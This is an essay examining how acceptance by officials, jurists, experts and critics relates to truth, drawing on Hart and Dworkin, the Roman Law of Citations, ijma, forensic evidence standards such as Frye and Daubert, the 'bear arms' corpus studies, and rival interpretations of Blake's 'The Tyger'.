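The study of Bob and Jill belongs to *experimental philosophy*, which uses the methods of psychology to study how people judge philosophical cases. In *Estimating the Reproducibility of Experimental Philosophy* (2021), Florian Cova and colleagues checked how reliable such experiments are. They chose 40 studies published between 2003 and 2015, and 20 research teams in eight countries repeated them. The teams reproduced about 70% of the results.

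In most of the original studies, researchers changed something in a story and measured how people's answers changed. These results held up much more often than those of the few studies that compared groups of people, which fits what happened to the study of Bob and Jill. One likely reason is that changing a story often has a large effect, which a sample of ordinary size can detect.

In 2003 Joshua Knobe ran the best-known study in experimental philosophy. He told people about a company chairman who starts a new programme purely for profit, knowing that it will also harm the environment, and 82% of them said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. Other people read the same story with "help" in place of "harm", and only 23% of them said that he helped it intentionally. Other researchers have found this difference many times.

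The result refutes the claim that people decide whether an act was intentional without considering whether it was good or bad. Philosophers often make such claims about ordinary judgement when they write that "we would say" something about a case, and an experiment can show that most people would not say it. Experiments can also give a reason to distrust a judgement, as the studies of order and wording do.

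Philosophers who accept Knobe's result still disagree about what it means. Some think that moral considerations are part of the concept of intentional action, so people are using the word "intentionally" correctly. Others think that people are so keen to blame the chairman that they misuse the word. More experiments may help show what goes on in people's minds when they answer, but not whether the word would be better used in some other way. Many philosophical claims also do not depend on judgements about cases. Researchers could poll people about determinism repeatedly and learn how many believe it without learning whether it is true.

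## How does law turn acceptance into authority?

Unlike a poll about determinism, a poll of what a country's judges treat as law would be strong evidence of what the law there is, because judges' acceptance helps make it the law. But judges and lawyers also rely on claims about history, language and science, and accepting those claims cannot make them true.

### What officials accept

H. L. A. Hart set out the best-known account of how acceptance creates law in *The Foundations of a Legal System*, a chapter of his book *The Concept of Law* (1961). In his example, a by-law of the Oxfordshire County Council is valid if a minister's order gave the council the power to make it. The order is valid if a statute gave the minister the power to make it, and the statute is valid because the Queen in Parliament enacted it. No further law explains why whatever the Queen in Parliament enacts is law.

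Hart called this last rule the *rule of recognition*. He thought it was neither valid nor invalid, just as the metre bar in Paris, then the standard for all measurements in metres, could not be the wrong length. The rule exists because judges and other officials use it to identify the law and criticize colleagues who depart from it. Whether they do so is a question of fact. Ordinary people need not accept the rule, or even know of it, as long as they generally obey the laws it identifies. Hart admitted that a society where only officials accepted the rule might be "deplorably sheeplike", but he saw no reason to deny that it had law.

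In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Legal Positivism* describes a case in which acceptance matters more than who enacted the law. Canada's constitution of 1982 came into force through an Act of the British Parliament. Repealing that Act would have no legal effect in Canada, though it would take the constitution away if legal authority depended only on who enacted the law. On Hart's theory, the repeal would have no effect because Canadian officials no longer treat Westminster as a source of their law.

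The rule of recognition therefore rests on acceptance, as money does, even when people accept it partly because others do. In the posthumous *Postscript* to his book (1994), Hart agreed with his critic Ronald Dworkin that there are two sorts of consensus. In a consensus of *independent conviction*, each person would hold the view whatever the others thought, as most people do about murder. In a consensus of *convention*, the fact that others agree is part of each person's reason for agreeing. English judges treat Acts of Parliament as supreme partly because other English judges do, so their agreement would be poor evidence of an independent fact, but it is enough to sustain a rule.

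The rule determines what counts as law but not whether that law is just. Hart pointed out that a society can have rules that bar people of a certain colour from its parks. A historian may likewise know that Athenian law allowed citizens to banish a man by vote, but not know whether this was ever justified.

An official's authority does not make the official right about the facts, just as a jury's guilty verdict does not prove that the defendant committed the crime. Hart compared courts to the scorer in a game, whose rulings have a special status under the rules even when they are mistaken.

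### Can every lawyer be wrong about the law?

Dworkin, who succeeded Hart as professor of jurisprudence at Oxford, argued that legal questions usually have right answers even when lawyers cannot agree on them. In *No Right Answer?* (1978), he imagines a statute that makes "sacrilegious contracts" invalid. Tom and Tim sign a contract on a Sunday, and Tom sues to enforce it. The public is divided about whether a Sunday contract is sacrilegious, and few of the legislators had considered the question. Many lawyers would say that the question has no right answer and that the judge has to choose.

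Dworkin thought the most influential argument for this view was that a claim cannot be true unless someone could prove it to any rational person who knew all the facts about the physical world and about what people do and think. He answered with a game in which scholars discuss Dickens's David Copperfield as if he were a real person. Under strict rules, they may call a statement about David true only if Dickens wrote it or it follows from what he wrote. Many questions then have no answer, including whether David had an affair with his schoolfriend Steerforth. Under looser rules, a statement is true if it explains David's words and actions better than its denial does. The question about Steerforth may now have an answer, even if competent players disagree about it. The question of David's blood type still has none, because his blood type would explain nothing in the book.

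Dworkin thought American lawyers follow something like the looser rules. A claim about the law is true if it follows from the best justification of the law that is already settled. A good justification has to fit most of the statutes and past decisions, and if two fit equally well, the morally superior one is better. He thought ties would be "so rare as to be exotic" in a legal system with so much settled law. On this view, Tom's contract is almost certainly either valid or invalid, and the whole profession could be wrong about which.

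In 1896, for example, the US Supreme Court upheld racial segregation on trains by seven votes to one, and it did not reject that reasoning for public schools until 1954. Someone who agrees with Dworkin can say the Constitution's promise of "equal protection" had forbidden segregation all along. Hart could say this too, if American officials accepted that promise as a moral test for laws and if there are moral facts, which he left open. Both philosophers agree that judges can make mistakes about the law, but Hart thought a moral test is part of the law only if officials accept it as such.

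Dworkin's defence of the game is less convincing. He argues that the players must have real reasons for their opinions, because they often agree and can usually tell when an opponent has a good argument. But shared training could produce the same result. Physicians trained on Galen's books could also recognize a good Galenic argument. Dworkin replies that even if a machine could predict each player's opinions from blood chemistry, the players would still have the reasons the game had taught them to recognize. That may be enough for a game, but it makes the standards of good argument depend on a practice people have accepted. He also says it is a question of fact whether a country's lawyers follow the strict rules or the loose ones. So even on Dworkin's account, acceptance helps to set the standards, although it does not decide which answer follows from them.

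Guest (2016), in *Dworkin's 'one-right-answer' thesis*, defends Dworkin with two arguments. The first is that nobody can avoid taking sides on questions of value, because anyone who denies that abortion is wrong is saying that it is permissible. The second is that if moral truth required proof, people would have to treat morality either as a matter of taste or as whatever convention demands. The second argument is a good reason not to require proof. The first overlooks Dworkin's own example of David's blood type, where it is neither true that David had type A blood nor true that he didn't. Similarly, a lawyer who thinks that Tom's contract is such a case has not said that it is invalid.

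Hart replied in the *Postscript* that the law leaves some cases unregulated, so judges have to make a little new law to decide them. He admitted that lawyers and judges talk in court as if the law always contained an answer, but noted that eminent judges such as Oliver Wendell Holmes and Lord Reid had said otherwise when reflecting on their work. Judges often look for a principle behind existing law, as Dworkin said they should, but different principles may support different answers. Unless the law also ranks the principles, the judge has to choose between them.

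This seems the stronger position. Dworkin may be right that exact ties are rare, but two justifications can also be hard to compare because each is better in a different way. If one fits the precedents better and the other is fairer, there may be no common scale for ranking them. Without such a scale, the case would have no right answer, so lawyers' agreement before the decision could not be evidence of one. Judges' acceptance of the decision afterwards would still make it law.

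Legal philosophers have not settled the dispute. Stavropoulos (2017), in *The Debate That Never Was*, reports that Brian Leiter declared Hart the winner but that few seem to agree. Dworkin answered the *Postscript* in a paper he presented in September 1994. Copies circulated widely by post and fax, but the paper stayed unpublished until 2017. Leiter mentioned it in 2003 but declined to discuss it, saying it was not for quotation. For over twenty years, legal philosophers could thus read Dworkin's reply but had no published text to answer. Longino's condition of public venues for criticism is meant to remove this sort of obstacle.

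### Counting jurists

Lawmakers have sometimes given scholars' opinions legal force. By the fifth century, Roman judges faced a mass of writings by jurists who often disagreed, and advocates could quote whichever one suited them. In 426 the emperors Theodosius II and Valentinian III sent the Roman Senate what historians call the Law of Citations, which Bassano includes in French translation in *Introduction historique au droit*. The emperors confirmed the writings of five jurists who had all been dead for more than a century: Papinian, Paul, Ulpian, Gaius and Modestinus. They gave Gaius the same authority as the others.

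If the jurists disagreed, the judge had to follow the majority. If they were evenly split, Papinian's side won, and if Papinian had not written on the point, the judge could choose. For example, Papinian and Gaius would prevail over Paul and Ulpian, but they would lose if Modestinus joined the other side.

Advocates could also cite older jurists whom the five had quoted, provided they confirmed the text by comparing manuscripts. Watson points out in *The Law of Citations and Classical Texts in the Post-Classical Period* that the emperors required no such check for the five themselves. A copying error in Ulpian could therefore change the vote.

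This was a poor way to find the best legal opinion. If five judges are each only slightly better than chance, a majority vote adds little accuracy even when they are independent, and these five were not. Modestinus had been Ulpian's student, and Paul had sat on Papinian's council. The emperors also repeated an earlier ban on Paul's and Ulpian's critical notes on Papinian, so Papinian, whose opinion broke ties, was protected from two of his ablest critics. *From the Law of Citations to Justinianʼs Digest* also raises the question of why Julian, the greatest jurist of his age, ranked below Gaius and Modestinus.

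The encyclopedia article *Law of Citations* quotes Watson, who called the law a low point of Roman jurisprudence because it found the correct opinion "by counting heads". The criticism is fair if the aim was to find the best opinion. But judges who couldn't weigh the arguments themselves needed a rule they could apply, and two judges who counted correctly would reach the same result. The majority's opinion became binding whether or not it was wise. When the emperor Justinian ordered a new compilation of the jurists' writings in 530, he told the compilers not to judge an opinion by the number of its supporters, since a single lesser author might have the better view. He also let them use the notes on Papinian.

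### When all the jurists agree

In Sunni Islamic law, agreement has a much higher standing. *Ijma*, or consensus, usually means agreement on a rule of religious law among all the qualified jurists of a generation, at any time after the Prophet Muhammad's death. Classical theorists ranked it third among the sources of law, after the Quran and the Prophet's example and before reasoning by analogy. Most held that a rule established this way is certain and that later jurists may not reopen it.

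These theorists thought that God, not the jurists, had made the law. Most required the jurists' agreement (ijma) to rest on a text or some other evidence, even if that evidence had not reached later generations. So under ijma, acceptance is evidence of what the law is, and that evidence is supposed to be conclusive. The theorists had to explain why jurists who could each make a mistake could not all make the same one. Al-Nazzam, a ninth-century theologian, is said to have held that they could.

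They could not answer him by pointing out that jurists agreed on the authority of ijma, because that would be circular. Some relied on a verse of the Quran (4:115) that warns against following a path other than that of the believers. Al-Ghazali, who died in 1111, thought the verse was not explicit enough and gave more weight to the Prophet's saying that his community would never agree on an error. No single report of this saying was certain, but many reports expressed the same idea in different words. Al-Ghazali argued that they could not all be false.

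His teacher al-Juwayni relied instead on how people normally behave. He argued that large numbers of scholars who live far apart and have different aims would not all treat a doubtful matter as certain unless they had conclusive evidence. This is close to Tucker's argument about historians, and Miller's objection applies here too, since doctors with different motives were all wrong about ulcers. Al-Juwayni's argument also works only if the scholars judged separately, which is doubtful if they had studied the same books. Believers who accept the Prophet's saying as authentic have a stronger reason to trust ijma, but that reason is religious and does not apply to agreement among other scholars.

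Even a jurist who accepts the theory has to find out whether everyone agreed. Ahmad ibn Hanbal, the founder of one of the four Sunni schools of law, reportedly said that whoever claims a consensus is lying, because people may have disagreed without the claimant knowing. Some theorists counted jurists as agreeing with a ruling if they had heard it and said nothing. Others objected that a silent jurist might be afraid or undecided. Once later jurists are not allowed to reopen a question, the lack of later objections shows very little.

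### Scholars as a subsidiary means

Modern international law gives scholars a smaller role. Article 38(1)(d) of the Statute of the International Court of Justice directs the Court to use judicial decisions and the teachings of "the most highly qualified publicists of the various nations" (scholars of international law) as "subsidiary means" for determining rules of law. A treaty binds the states that joined it because they consented, and a custom binds states because they follow it and regard it as law. A scholar can document such a custom but can't create one by writing about it. The Court rarely cites scholars in its judgments, although judges cite them more often in separate opinions.

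In 2021 the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, took up the question of which materials can help determine what international law is. Its drafting committee produced a complete set of draft conclusions in May 2025. *Subsidiary means for the determination of rules of international law* (2025) treats these materials as aids to determining the law, not as a source of it. Under the draft, lawyers should weigh them by how representative they are, the quality of the reasoning, the expertise of those involved, how far they agree and how states have received the work. The draft gives special weight to views shared by experts from different legal systems and regions, and mentions gender and linguistic diversity.

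These criteria resemble Miller's conditions for trusting a consensus, and they suit a question of fact such as whether states follow a custom. But if states come to follow a rule because scholars have said it exists, the scholars' claim may become true even if it was false when they made it. The reaction of states is then evidence about the scholars' accuracy and may also help to create the rule.

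### "Bear arms" in the archives

In *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008), the US Supreme Court struck down Washington's handgun ban by five votes to four. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the majority that in the founding era, "bear arms" meant to carry weapons in case of a confrontation. He acknowledged that the phrase could also have a military meaning, but thought this meaning was unequivocal only when the phrase was followed by "against", as in bearing arms against an enemy. Justice John Paul Stevens, in dissent, read the phrase as an idiom for serving as a soldier.

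*Heller* is binding because American courts accept the Supreme Court's decisions as binding. The Court applied the right to the states in 2010 and to carrying guns in public in 2022, but these decisions added no evidence about how people used the phrase in 1791.

In 2018 Brigham Young University's law school released two publicly searchable collections of old texts. According to an article on the History News Network, one contains about 140 million words of American documents from 1760 to 1799, and the other more than a billion words of British English from 1475 to 1800. The linguist Dennis Baron, who had signed a brief in *Heller* in favour of the military reading, searched them within a day. *The coming corpus-based reexamination of the Second Amendment*, a post on the blog Language Log, reports that he found about 1,500 uses of "bear arms", not counting duplicates, and that all but a handful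 were clearly military. In *Corpus Evidence Illuminates the Meaning of Bear Arms* (2019), Baron counted only seven uses that were ambiguous or had no military connotation.

Neal Goldfarb, a lawyer who writes about language, sorted the examples into those that were at least arguably consistent with *Heller* and those that were not. He concluded that people had most likely understood the phrase in the amendment to mean serving in a militia. His series of posts, *Corpora and the Second Amendment*, links to the data, so readers can check his classification line by line. They can also repeat the search and classify the results themselves, which is closer to replication than most legal scholarship gets.

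Defenders of *Heller* can reply that a military setting does not prove a military meaning. A sentence about soldiers who bear arms may mean only that they carry weapons. The totals can also mislead, because people wrote about armies far more than about private citizens carrying guns. Suppose writers mentioned soldiers' arms 50 times as often as private citizens' and were equally likely to use "bear arms" for either. About 98% of the uses would still be military. A better test would collect passages about private people carrying guns and check which words the writers used. If they nearly always wrote "carry" rather than "bear", the rarity of private uses would count strongly against Scalia.

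Another reply is that the amendment protects a right to keep arms as well as to bear them. Phillips and Blackman (2024) assessed Scalia's and Stevens's claims about four phrases, including "keep arms" and "right of the people". In an earlier article on the Cato Institute's website, they reported that about 30% of the uses of "keep arms" they found referred to individual purposes, and that no single sense was dominant. Among the passages they found that mention arms in connection with rights, about 40% had a militia sense and about 25% an individual one. They thought Scalia might have been wrong about the most common meaning of "bear arms" but still right about "keep arms".

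The searches have therefore weakened one of Scalia's premises, but they have not settled what the whole amendment meant. Collections of text are better evidence of how people used a two-word phrase than of how readers understood a long sentence with several clauses. For the meaning of the phrase, they are better evidence than a count of justices or law professors, many of whom relied on the same few quotations.

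### Scientific acceptance in court

Judges, who usually aren't scientists, also have to decide which scientific claims jurors may hear. In 1923 James Frye was appealing a murder conviction in Washington. His lawyers had wanted an expert to testify that changes in his blood pressure showed he was telling the truth when he denied the killing. In *Frye v. United States*, the appeals court rejected this testimony because the blood pressure test had not gained "general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs". Many American courts adopted this standard.

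The *Frye* test treats acceptance as evidence. A judge who cannot assess a technique asks whether the people who can assess it trust it. This will exclude some sound techniques while they are new, but the more serious problem is choosing which field must accept the technique. Physiologists and psychologists might reject a lie detector that nearly all professional examiners accept. If the field consists only of people who earn their living from a technique, nearly any technique will pass.

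The Supreme Court replaced *Frye* in federal courts with *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about whether a drug for morning sickness had caused birth defects. The Court held that the Federal Rules of Evidence, which Congress enacted in 1975, ruled out general acceptance as the sole test. General acceptance became one factor among several. Judges should also ask whether the theory can be tested and has been, whether it has been through peer review, how often the technique gives wrong results, and whether standards exist for using it.

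The Court quoted Popper on falsifiability. Chief Justice William Rehnquist, who dissented in part, said he was at a loss to know what the word meant and suspected that some trial judges would be too. The Court was clearer in *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), where it extended judges' duty to check reliability to all expert testimony. It said that general acceptance within an unreliable discipline, such as astrology, does not help show that testimony is reliable.

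### Hair and teeth

Courts have relied on practitioners' acceptance to admit comparisons of hairs and bite marks as evidence. For decades, examiners at the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) compared hairs from crime scenes with suspects' hairs under a microscope. They trained many state examiners in the method, and courts across the country accepted the results. But nobody had measured how common different features of hair are, so an examiner who found two hairs alike couldn't say how many other people had similar hair. If one person in a hundred had similar hair, a city of 600,000 would contain about 6,000 such people.

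DNA testing gave researchers a separate way to check hair comparisons. In a 2002 study by two FBI scientists, mitochondrial DNA showed that nine of the 80 hairs examiners had linked to particular people under the microscope, or 11%, came from someone else. In 2015 the FBI announced the first results of a review of old trials. Examiners had given evidence against the defendant in 268 of them, and in 257, or 96%, they had made statements that went beyond the science. At least 33 of the defendants in those cases had received death sentences. The 96% figure measures how often examiners overstated their results, not how often they picked the wrong person, and some of the defendants were certainly guilty.

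Santae Tribble went to prison for the 1978 killing of a Washington taxi driver after an examiner said that a hair in a stocking mask matched his. The prosecutor suggested to the jury that there might be a one in ten million chance that the hair was someone else's. In 2012, DNA tests showed that none of the hairs in the stocking was Tribble's and that one came from a dog.

Bite-mark comparison rested on even less evidence. Forensic dentists assumed that each person's front teeth are unique, that skin records their pattern faithfully, and that an expert can match the two. In *People v. Marx* (1975), a California court admitted bite-mark evidence while acknowledging that there was no established science of identifying people from bite marks. Later courts cited *Marx* and one another to show that the method was accepted. This looks like an informational cascade, since each new decision made acceptance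 seem broader without adding evidence that the method worked.

In a study that became public in 2015, 39 certified bite-mark analysts looked at photographs of 100 injuries. They agreed unanimously in only four cases on whether there was enough evidence to give an opinion. Unanimity is a strict test, since 39 people who each had a 92% chance of giving the usual answer would be unanimous only about 4% of the time. But when the analysts went on to say whether the injury was a human bite, at least 90% of them agreed in only 16 cases. In 2022 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government laboratory, concluded in a draft review that bite-mark analysis lacks a sufficient scientific foundation.

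Experts at a trial can all agree and still be wrong. In Virginia in 1982, an attacker murdered a man and raped and bit his wife. Six forensic dentists linked the bite marks to Keith Harward's teeth. Harward spent 33 years in prison before DNA evidence cleared him in 2016 and identified another man. The dentists had compared the same marks using the same untested assumptions, so their agreement added little evidence that they were right.

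Practitioners had some reason to think their methods worked, because juries usually convicted the people they identified. But the jurors had heard the practitioners' evidence, so a conviction was not an independent check. An examiner could make the same mistake for an entire career and see it confirmed each time. Testing examiners on samples whose source the researchers knew would have avoided this problem without requiring DNA.

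### The rule since 2023

*Daubert* should have kept much of this evidence out of federal courts, but many judges went on admitting it because earlier judges had. Some also let jurors decide whether an expert had enough data or had applied a method properly. One explanation for such mistakes, given in the Federalist Society's *A Brief Guide to the 2023 Amendments*, is that the standard of proof was hard to find. Rule 702, the federal rule on expert testimony, did not mention it, and *Daubert* gave it only in a footnote.

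Forensic science helped prompt a change to Rule 702. Judicature's *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* describes a conversation with Eric Lander, who was co-chairing a review of forensic testimony for President Obama's science advisers. Lander asked whether the rules committee could "change a comma" in the rule so it could attach a long note on the reliability of forensic evidence. The answer was no, because the committee writes notes only to explain real changes to a rule.

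The real change took effect on 1 December 2023. Under the text printed in Trial Magazine (2025), the party that calls an expert must show the judge that it is "more likely than not" that the testimony rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods, and that the expert's opinion reliably applies those methods to the case. The last requirement is meant to prevent overstatement. For example, an examiner whose method can show only that two hairs look alike should not testify that they came from the same head. The committee's note advises forensic experts not to claim complete certainty if their method is subjective and could therefore be mistaken.

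General acceptance is still a factor federal judges may consider. Most states have adopted *Daubert* or something close to it, but others, including New York, Illinois and Pennsylvania, use versions of the *Frye* test. In 2013 a Manhattan judge applying *Frye* refused to exclude bite-mark evidence from a murder case.

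## What makes a reading of a literary text acceptable?

DNA tests eventually showed that six dentists had been wrong to match a bite mark to Keith Harward's teeth. Critics who disagree about a poem have no such test. They can quote the poem, compare it with the poet's other work and try to persuade one another. If they come to agree, they may have found the right reading, or only one that suits the critical fashion of their time.

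### The dispute over "The Tyger"

Blake's poem begins "Tyger Tyger, burning bright, / In the forests of the night". The speaker wonders who could have made the animal and finally asks it, "Did he who made the Lamb make thee?" In 1954 the poet and critic Kathleen Raine answered no. She read the tiger as a symbol of predatory selfishness, since it lives by killing other creatures. She also thought Blake had drawn on Jewish mystical writings that distinguish a supreme god from lesser ones. Ten years later the critic E. D. Hirsch argued that the poem celebrates "the holiness of tigerness" and satirizes the Lamb.

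Raine and Hirsch both wrote that their readings were beyond doubt, and both found support in the word "forests". Raine said that Blake used the word only for the natural, "fallen" world. Hirsch thought it suggested tall, straight forms, as orderly as the tiger's stripes.

In *What Makes an Interpretation Acceptable?*, a chapter of *Is There a Text in This Class?* (1980), Fish concluded that nothing in the poem could settle the critics' disagreement about the tiger. He thought each critic had already decided what the tiger was and read the word "forests" accordingly. In his view, the mystical writings occurred to Raine as a source only because she had already decided that the Lamb's maker did not make the tiger.

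Some later critics said that the tiger is both good and evil, or neither. Others said that the speaker is not Blake, or that the tiger is the poem itself. *"Did he who made the Lamb make the… Tyger"?*, an article in a journal of Blake studies, argues that the "thee" in the famous question is not a tiger.

Raine's claim about "forests" is easier to check than Fish suggests, because a reader can look up every forest in Blake's work. In *Europe*, another poem that Blake printed in 1794, man flees and hides "in forests of night", which fits Raine's reading well. But the same line also mentions "eternal forests", which divide into separate worlds. Those forests seem to exist before the fall, and if they do, Raine's "never" is wrong. Fish could object that *Europe* is relevant only to someone who expects a poet to use words consistently, but Raine did expect that, so the line counts against her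 on her own assumptions, though it doesn't show whether the tiger is evil.

### What did Blake mean?

Hirsch thought such disputes have a right answer, because a reading is a hypothesis about what the author meant. In *Validity in Interpretation* (1967), he distinguished a text's *meaning*, which the author fixed and never changes, from its *significance*, which depends on the reader's circumstances. The furnace and the hammer in "The Tyger" may make a reader today think of nuclear weapons. That can be part of the poem's significance, but Blake can't have meant it. If Hirsch is right, critics' agreement about a poem's meaning is at best evidence, since they could all misunderstand the author.

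Critics often defend a reading by showing that it makes the parts of a poem fit together. Hirsch pointed out in his essay *Objective Interpretation* (1960) that rival readings may each be coherent, so the critic also has to ask which is more probable given the author's typical outlook. One of his examples was a short poem in which Wordsworth describes a dead woman, "Rolled round in earth's diurnal course, / With rocks, and stones, and trees." Cleanth Brooks thought the lines expressed horror at her lifelessness, while F. W. Bateson took them to mean that she had become part of a living nature. Hirsch preferred Bateson's reading because Wordsworth thought of nature as alive when he wrote the poem.

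Hirsch himself said that this kind of evidence can show only that a reading is probable. A grieving poet may well write something untypical. The method also gives an uncertain result for "The Tyger". Blake had written a few years earlier that "the tygers of wrath are wiser than the horses of instruction", which favours reading the tiger as holy. But that line is one of the "Proverbs of Hell" in *The Marriage of Heaven and Hell*, and critics disagree about how far the devils in that book express his own views.

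Hirsch expected critics to find decisive evidence only rarely. A chemist may be able to design an experiment that refutes one of two hypotheses, but a critic has to use whatever evidence happens to survive. If that evidence clearly refuted one reading, the two would not be serious rivals, so usually neither can be ruled out and each has some support.

The philosopher Gary Madison, in *A Critique of Hirsch's Validity*, objects that Hirsch never asks whether interpretation can be a science. Hirsch argues only that such a science would need a fixed object, and then supplies one by calling the author's meaning changeless. Madison is right that needing a fixed meaning does not prove one exists. Still, what a person meant is often an ordinary historical fact, as when someone asks a friend for a lift to the station. Hirsch's theory has more trouble with authors who had not made up their minds. If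 Blake did not know whether the tiger was holy, he left the question open, and Raine and Hirsch were both wrong to give it a definite answer.

### What a community of critics will allow

The critic Wayne Booth thought that some readings of any text are plainly wrong, and that the text excludes them. Fish agreed that critics are right to reject some readings, but denied that the text excludes them. To make the point, he invented a reading of "The Tyger" as a poem about digestion. In this reading, the speaker has broken a religious ban on eating tiger meat, and the forbidden food burns as it moves through the "forests" of his intestines. Fish thought critics would find this ridiculous only because they had no recognized method of reading that would produce it.

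Critics learn the recognized methods during their training. One of Fish's students told him that she could win approval in any literature class by finding a tension between nature and culture in the text, or by arguing that the text was about its own composition. She could not win approval by saying that the ghost of her Aunt Tilly had inspired the text.

The methods critics accept also change. Around 1960 a reviewer could dismiss a book of criticism just by showing that it relied on readers' responses, which a famous essay by W. K. Wimsatt and Monroe Beardsley had called a fallacy. By 1980 critics who studied readers' responses had their own newsletter and regular conference sessions. Many of their colleagues still rejected the approach, but Fish called it acceptable because those colleagues now had to argue against it.

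For Fish, then, a reading is valid because a community of critics accepts it, much as Hart's rule of recognition rests on officials' acceptance. The obvious objection is that this view implies the community could never be wrong, since its own methods would decide what the facts about a poem are.

Fish's theory allows individual critics to be wrong, because every community rejects some readings. A community's standards can change, and no dispute is settled for good, so later critics may judge an accepted reading to be a mistake. Fish also denied that his theory forces anyone to treat all readings as equally good, since people cannot step outside their own beliefs and always judge by standards that seem right to them.

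This explains how a community can come to think it was wrong, but not how it could have been wrong all along. Fish's own example, from *Pride and Prejudice*, shows the difference. The clergyman Mr Collins proposes to Elizabeth Bennet by listing his reasons for marrying and gets to his feelings last. Nearly everyone takes this as a joke against him. Fish imagines that scholars find a letter or a lost manuscript, become persuaded that Austen was celebrating the life of the country gentry, and begin to take Mr Collins seriously.

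If that happened, most critics would say the letter had shown they were wrong. Fish could reply that a letter counts as evidence only because critics have agreed to care about what authors believed. That is true, but their agreement does not determine what Austen believed. As with Dworkin's lawyers, acceptance helps set the standards but does not determine which answer meets them.

The meanings of words raise a similar problem. Wordsworth wrote of some daffodils that "a poet could not but be gay" in their company. He meant "cheerful", and the word did not yet refer to sexual orientation. If every critic today took the line to be about Wordsworth's sexuality, they would all be wrong about what it meant when he published it in 1807. The community of English speakers in Wordsworth's day fixed that meaning, and agreement among present-day critics cannot change it.

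Fish is more convincing about questions that the author's beliefs and the language of the time leave open, such as whether a poem's treatment of the reader matters more than its structure. On these questions, critics' agreement mostly shows what they currently value. Fish also describes a shared bias. Critics earn credit for a new reading by showing that earlier ones missed something and that the poem is better than people had realized. A critic who concludes that "The Tyger" is muddled can expect less credit, even if that conclusion is correct.

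### Can the text rule a reading out?

The Italian novelist and theorist Umberto Eco argued in 1962 that readers help make a text's meaning, but later thought that critics had taken the idea too far. In his Cambridge lectures, *Interpretation and Overinterpretation*, Eco (1990) proposed a principle modelled on Popper's. It holds that critics can show that some readings of a text are bad, even if no rule identifies the best one.

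Eco imagined Jack the Ripper explaining that he had murdered because of his interpretation of Saint Luke's Gospel. Eco thought nearly everyone would call this reading preposterous, and that one such case refutes the claim that interpretation has no public criteria. It does, but it doesn't refute Fish, who also believes in public criteria. Fish would say that readers of the Gospel, not its words, rule out the murderer's reading.

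Eco's other main example better supports the view that the text itself limits how it can be read. In a story from 1641, a servant carries a basket of figs and a letter stating how many there are. He eats some on the way and is caught because the number no longer matches the letter. Eco supposes that the letter is later found in a bottle, without the figs, basket or servant. The finder may suspect a code or an allegory, but still has to start from the fact that the letter mentions figs and not apples. A community's conventions are involved here too, since the finder needs to know the language, but the finder cannot change those conventions by joining a new school of criticism.

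Eco judged less obvious cases by three conditions borrowed from detective work. A detail is a sign of something hidden only if it has no simpler explanation, points to one cause or a few, and fits the other evidence. A common newspaper found at a crime scene may be the victim's own, and if it isn't, it could belong to any of a million suspects. A unique jewel found there is a real clue if its owner can no longer produce it.

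Fish's digestive reading of "The Tyger" fails these conditions. A simpler explanation of the burning is that the poem describes a fierce animal with bright eyes. The poem never mentions eating. If critics may treat any fire as heartburn and any dark place as a gut, they could find indigestion in hundreds of poems. Popper made the same complaint about Freud's and Adler's theories. These are reasons to reject the reading even if a journal would publish it, although Fish could say that a preference for simple explanations is itself one of the community's standards.

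In *Falsification of Interpretive Hypotheses in the Humanities*, Teske (2018) goes further than Eco and sets out the logic of refuting a reading. If a reading p implies some statement q about the text, and q is false, then p is false. Her clearest example concerns John Galsworthy's story "The Japanese Quince", in which two businessmen, troubled by the scent of a flowering tree, go out into the garden, meet there, and retreat to their houses in embarrassment. One of her students wrote that the story shows people finding peace in nature. If it did, somebody in the story should find peace there or argue that it is possible, or the story's form should give the reader an experience of it. Teske found none of these, so she rejected the reading.

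Even this case takes some judgement. The two men do smile briefly as they look at the tree. Teske answers that the rest of the story dwells on their anxiety and awkwardness. Her answer is persuasive, but it relies on weighing one part of the text against the rest, which is less decisive than finding a black swan.

The method works even less well on harder texts. In an ironic story, the narrator may say the opposite of what the story means. A critic then needs one interpretation to refute another, and either could be wrong. Some works also contradict themselves. Eco reports that Giuseppe Sermonti read "Little Red Riding Hood" as a coded account of a chemical process that produces pure mercury. Valentina Pisanty objected that the hood should then have turned silver by the end, but it is still red. Teske notes that the objection works only if the tale is consistent.

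A text may also leave events undescribed. In *Cane*, Jean Toomer never states directly what happened to the baby of a woman named Karintha. Thomas Trzyna thinks the evidence suggests that she killed it, and treats the view that it was stillborn as more or less refuted. Teske replies that a claim about an event the book does not describe cannot contradict the text, and at most has less support.

Teske wants critics to keep some readings that contradict the text. For example, the philosopher Hans Blumenberg read Descartes's *Meditations* as a record of horror at being in the power of an indifferent God, although Descartes argues that a good God exists and does not deceive us. Teske thinks such a misreading can still teach people something about life, provided nobody passes it off as what Descartes said.

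The method is good at catching beginners' mistakes. For example, the text of "The Tyger" rules out the claim that its speaker finds the tiger unimpressive. But Teske herself observes that published readings rarely contradict their texts, because scholars normally check for this before they publish. The poem contradicts neither Raine's reading nor Hirsch's, because it leaves the question about the Lamb unanswered. If nearly every published reading passes the test, passing it gives little reason to prefer one reading to another.

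### Armstrong's three tests

Armstrong (1983), in *The Conflict of Interpretations and the Limits of Pluralism*, proposed three tests that might narrow the range of acceptable readings. A reading should be *inclusive*, fitting as much of the text as possible. It should have *efficacy*, meaning that its assumptions keep helping the critic understand more. And it should have *intersubjectivity*, meaning that other people agree with it. Armstrong thought that these tests show some readings to be wrong, but that critics who start with different ideas about literature can still legitimately disagree.

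In "The Tyger", for example, the stars throw down their spears and weep. A critic who thinks the tiger is evil can explain the line by saying that the stars weep at its creation, and one who thinks the tiger is holy can explain it by saying that they surrender in awe.

Adele Davidson criticized the tests in *Limited Pluralism*, an exchange of letters with Armstrong in 1984. She pointed out that a critic as ingenious as Fish can always reconcile an awkward detail with a reading, though this may weaken the reading as a whole. She therefore argued that critics should ask how well the parts fit together, not just how many the reading covers. Armstrong replied that he had never meant inclusiveness as a count of parts, and that critics with different conceptions of a whole will disagree about which reading fits together best.

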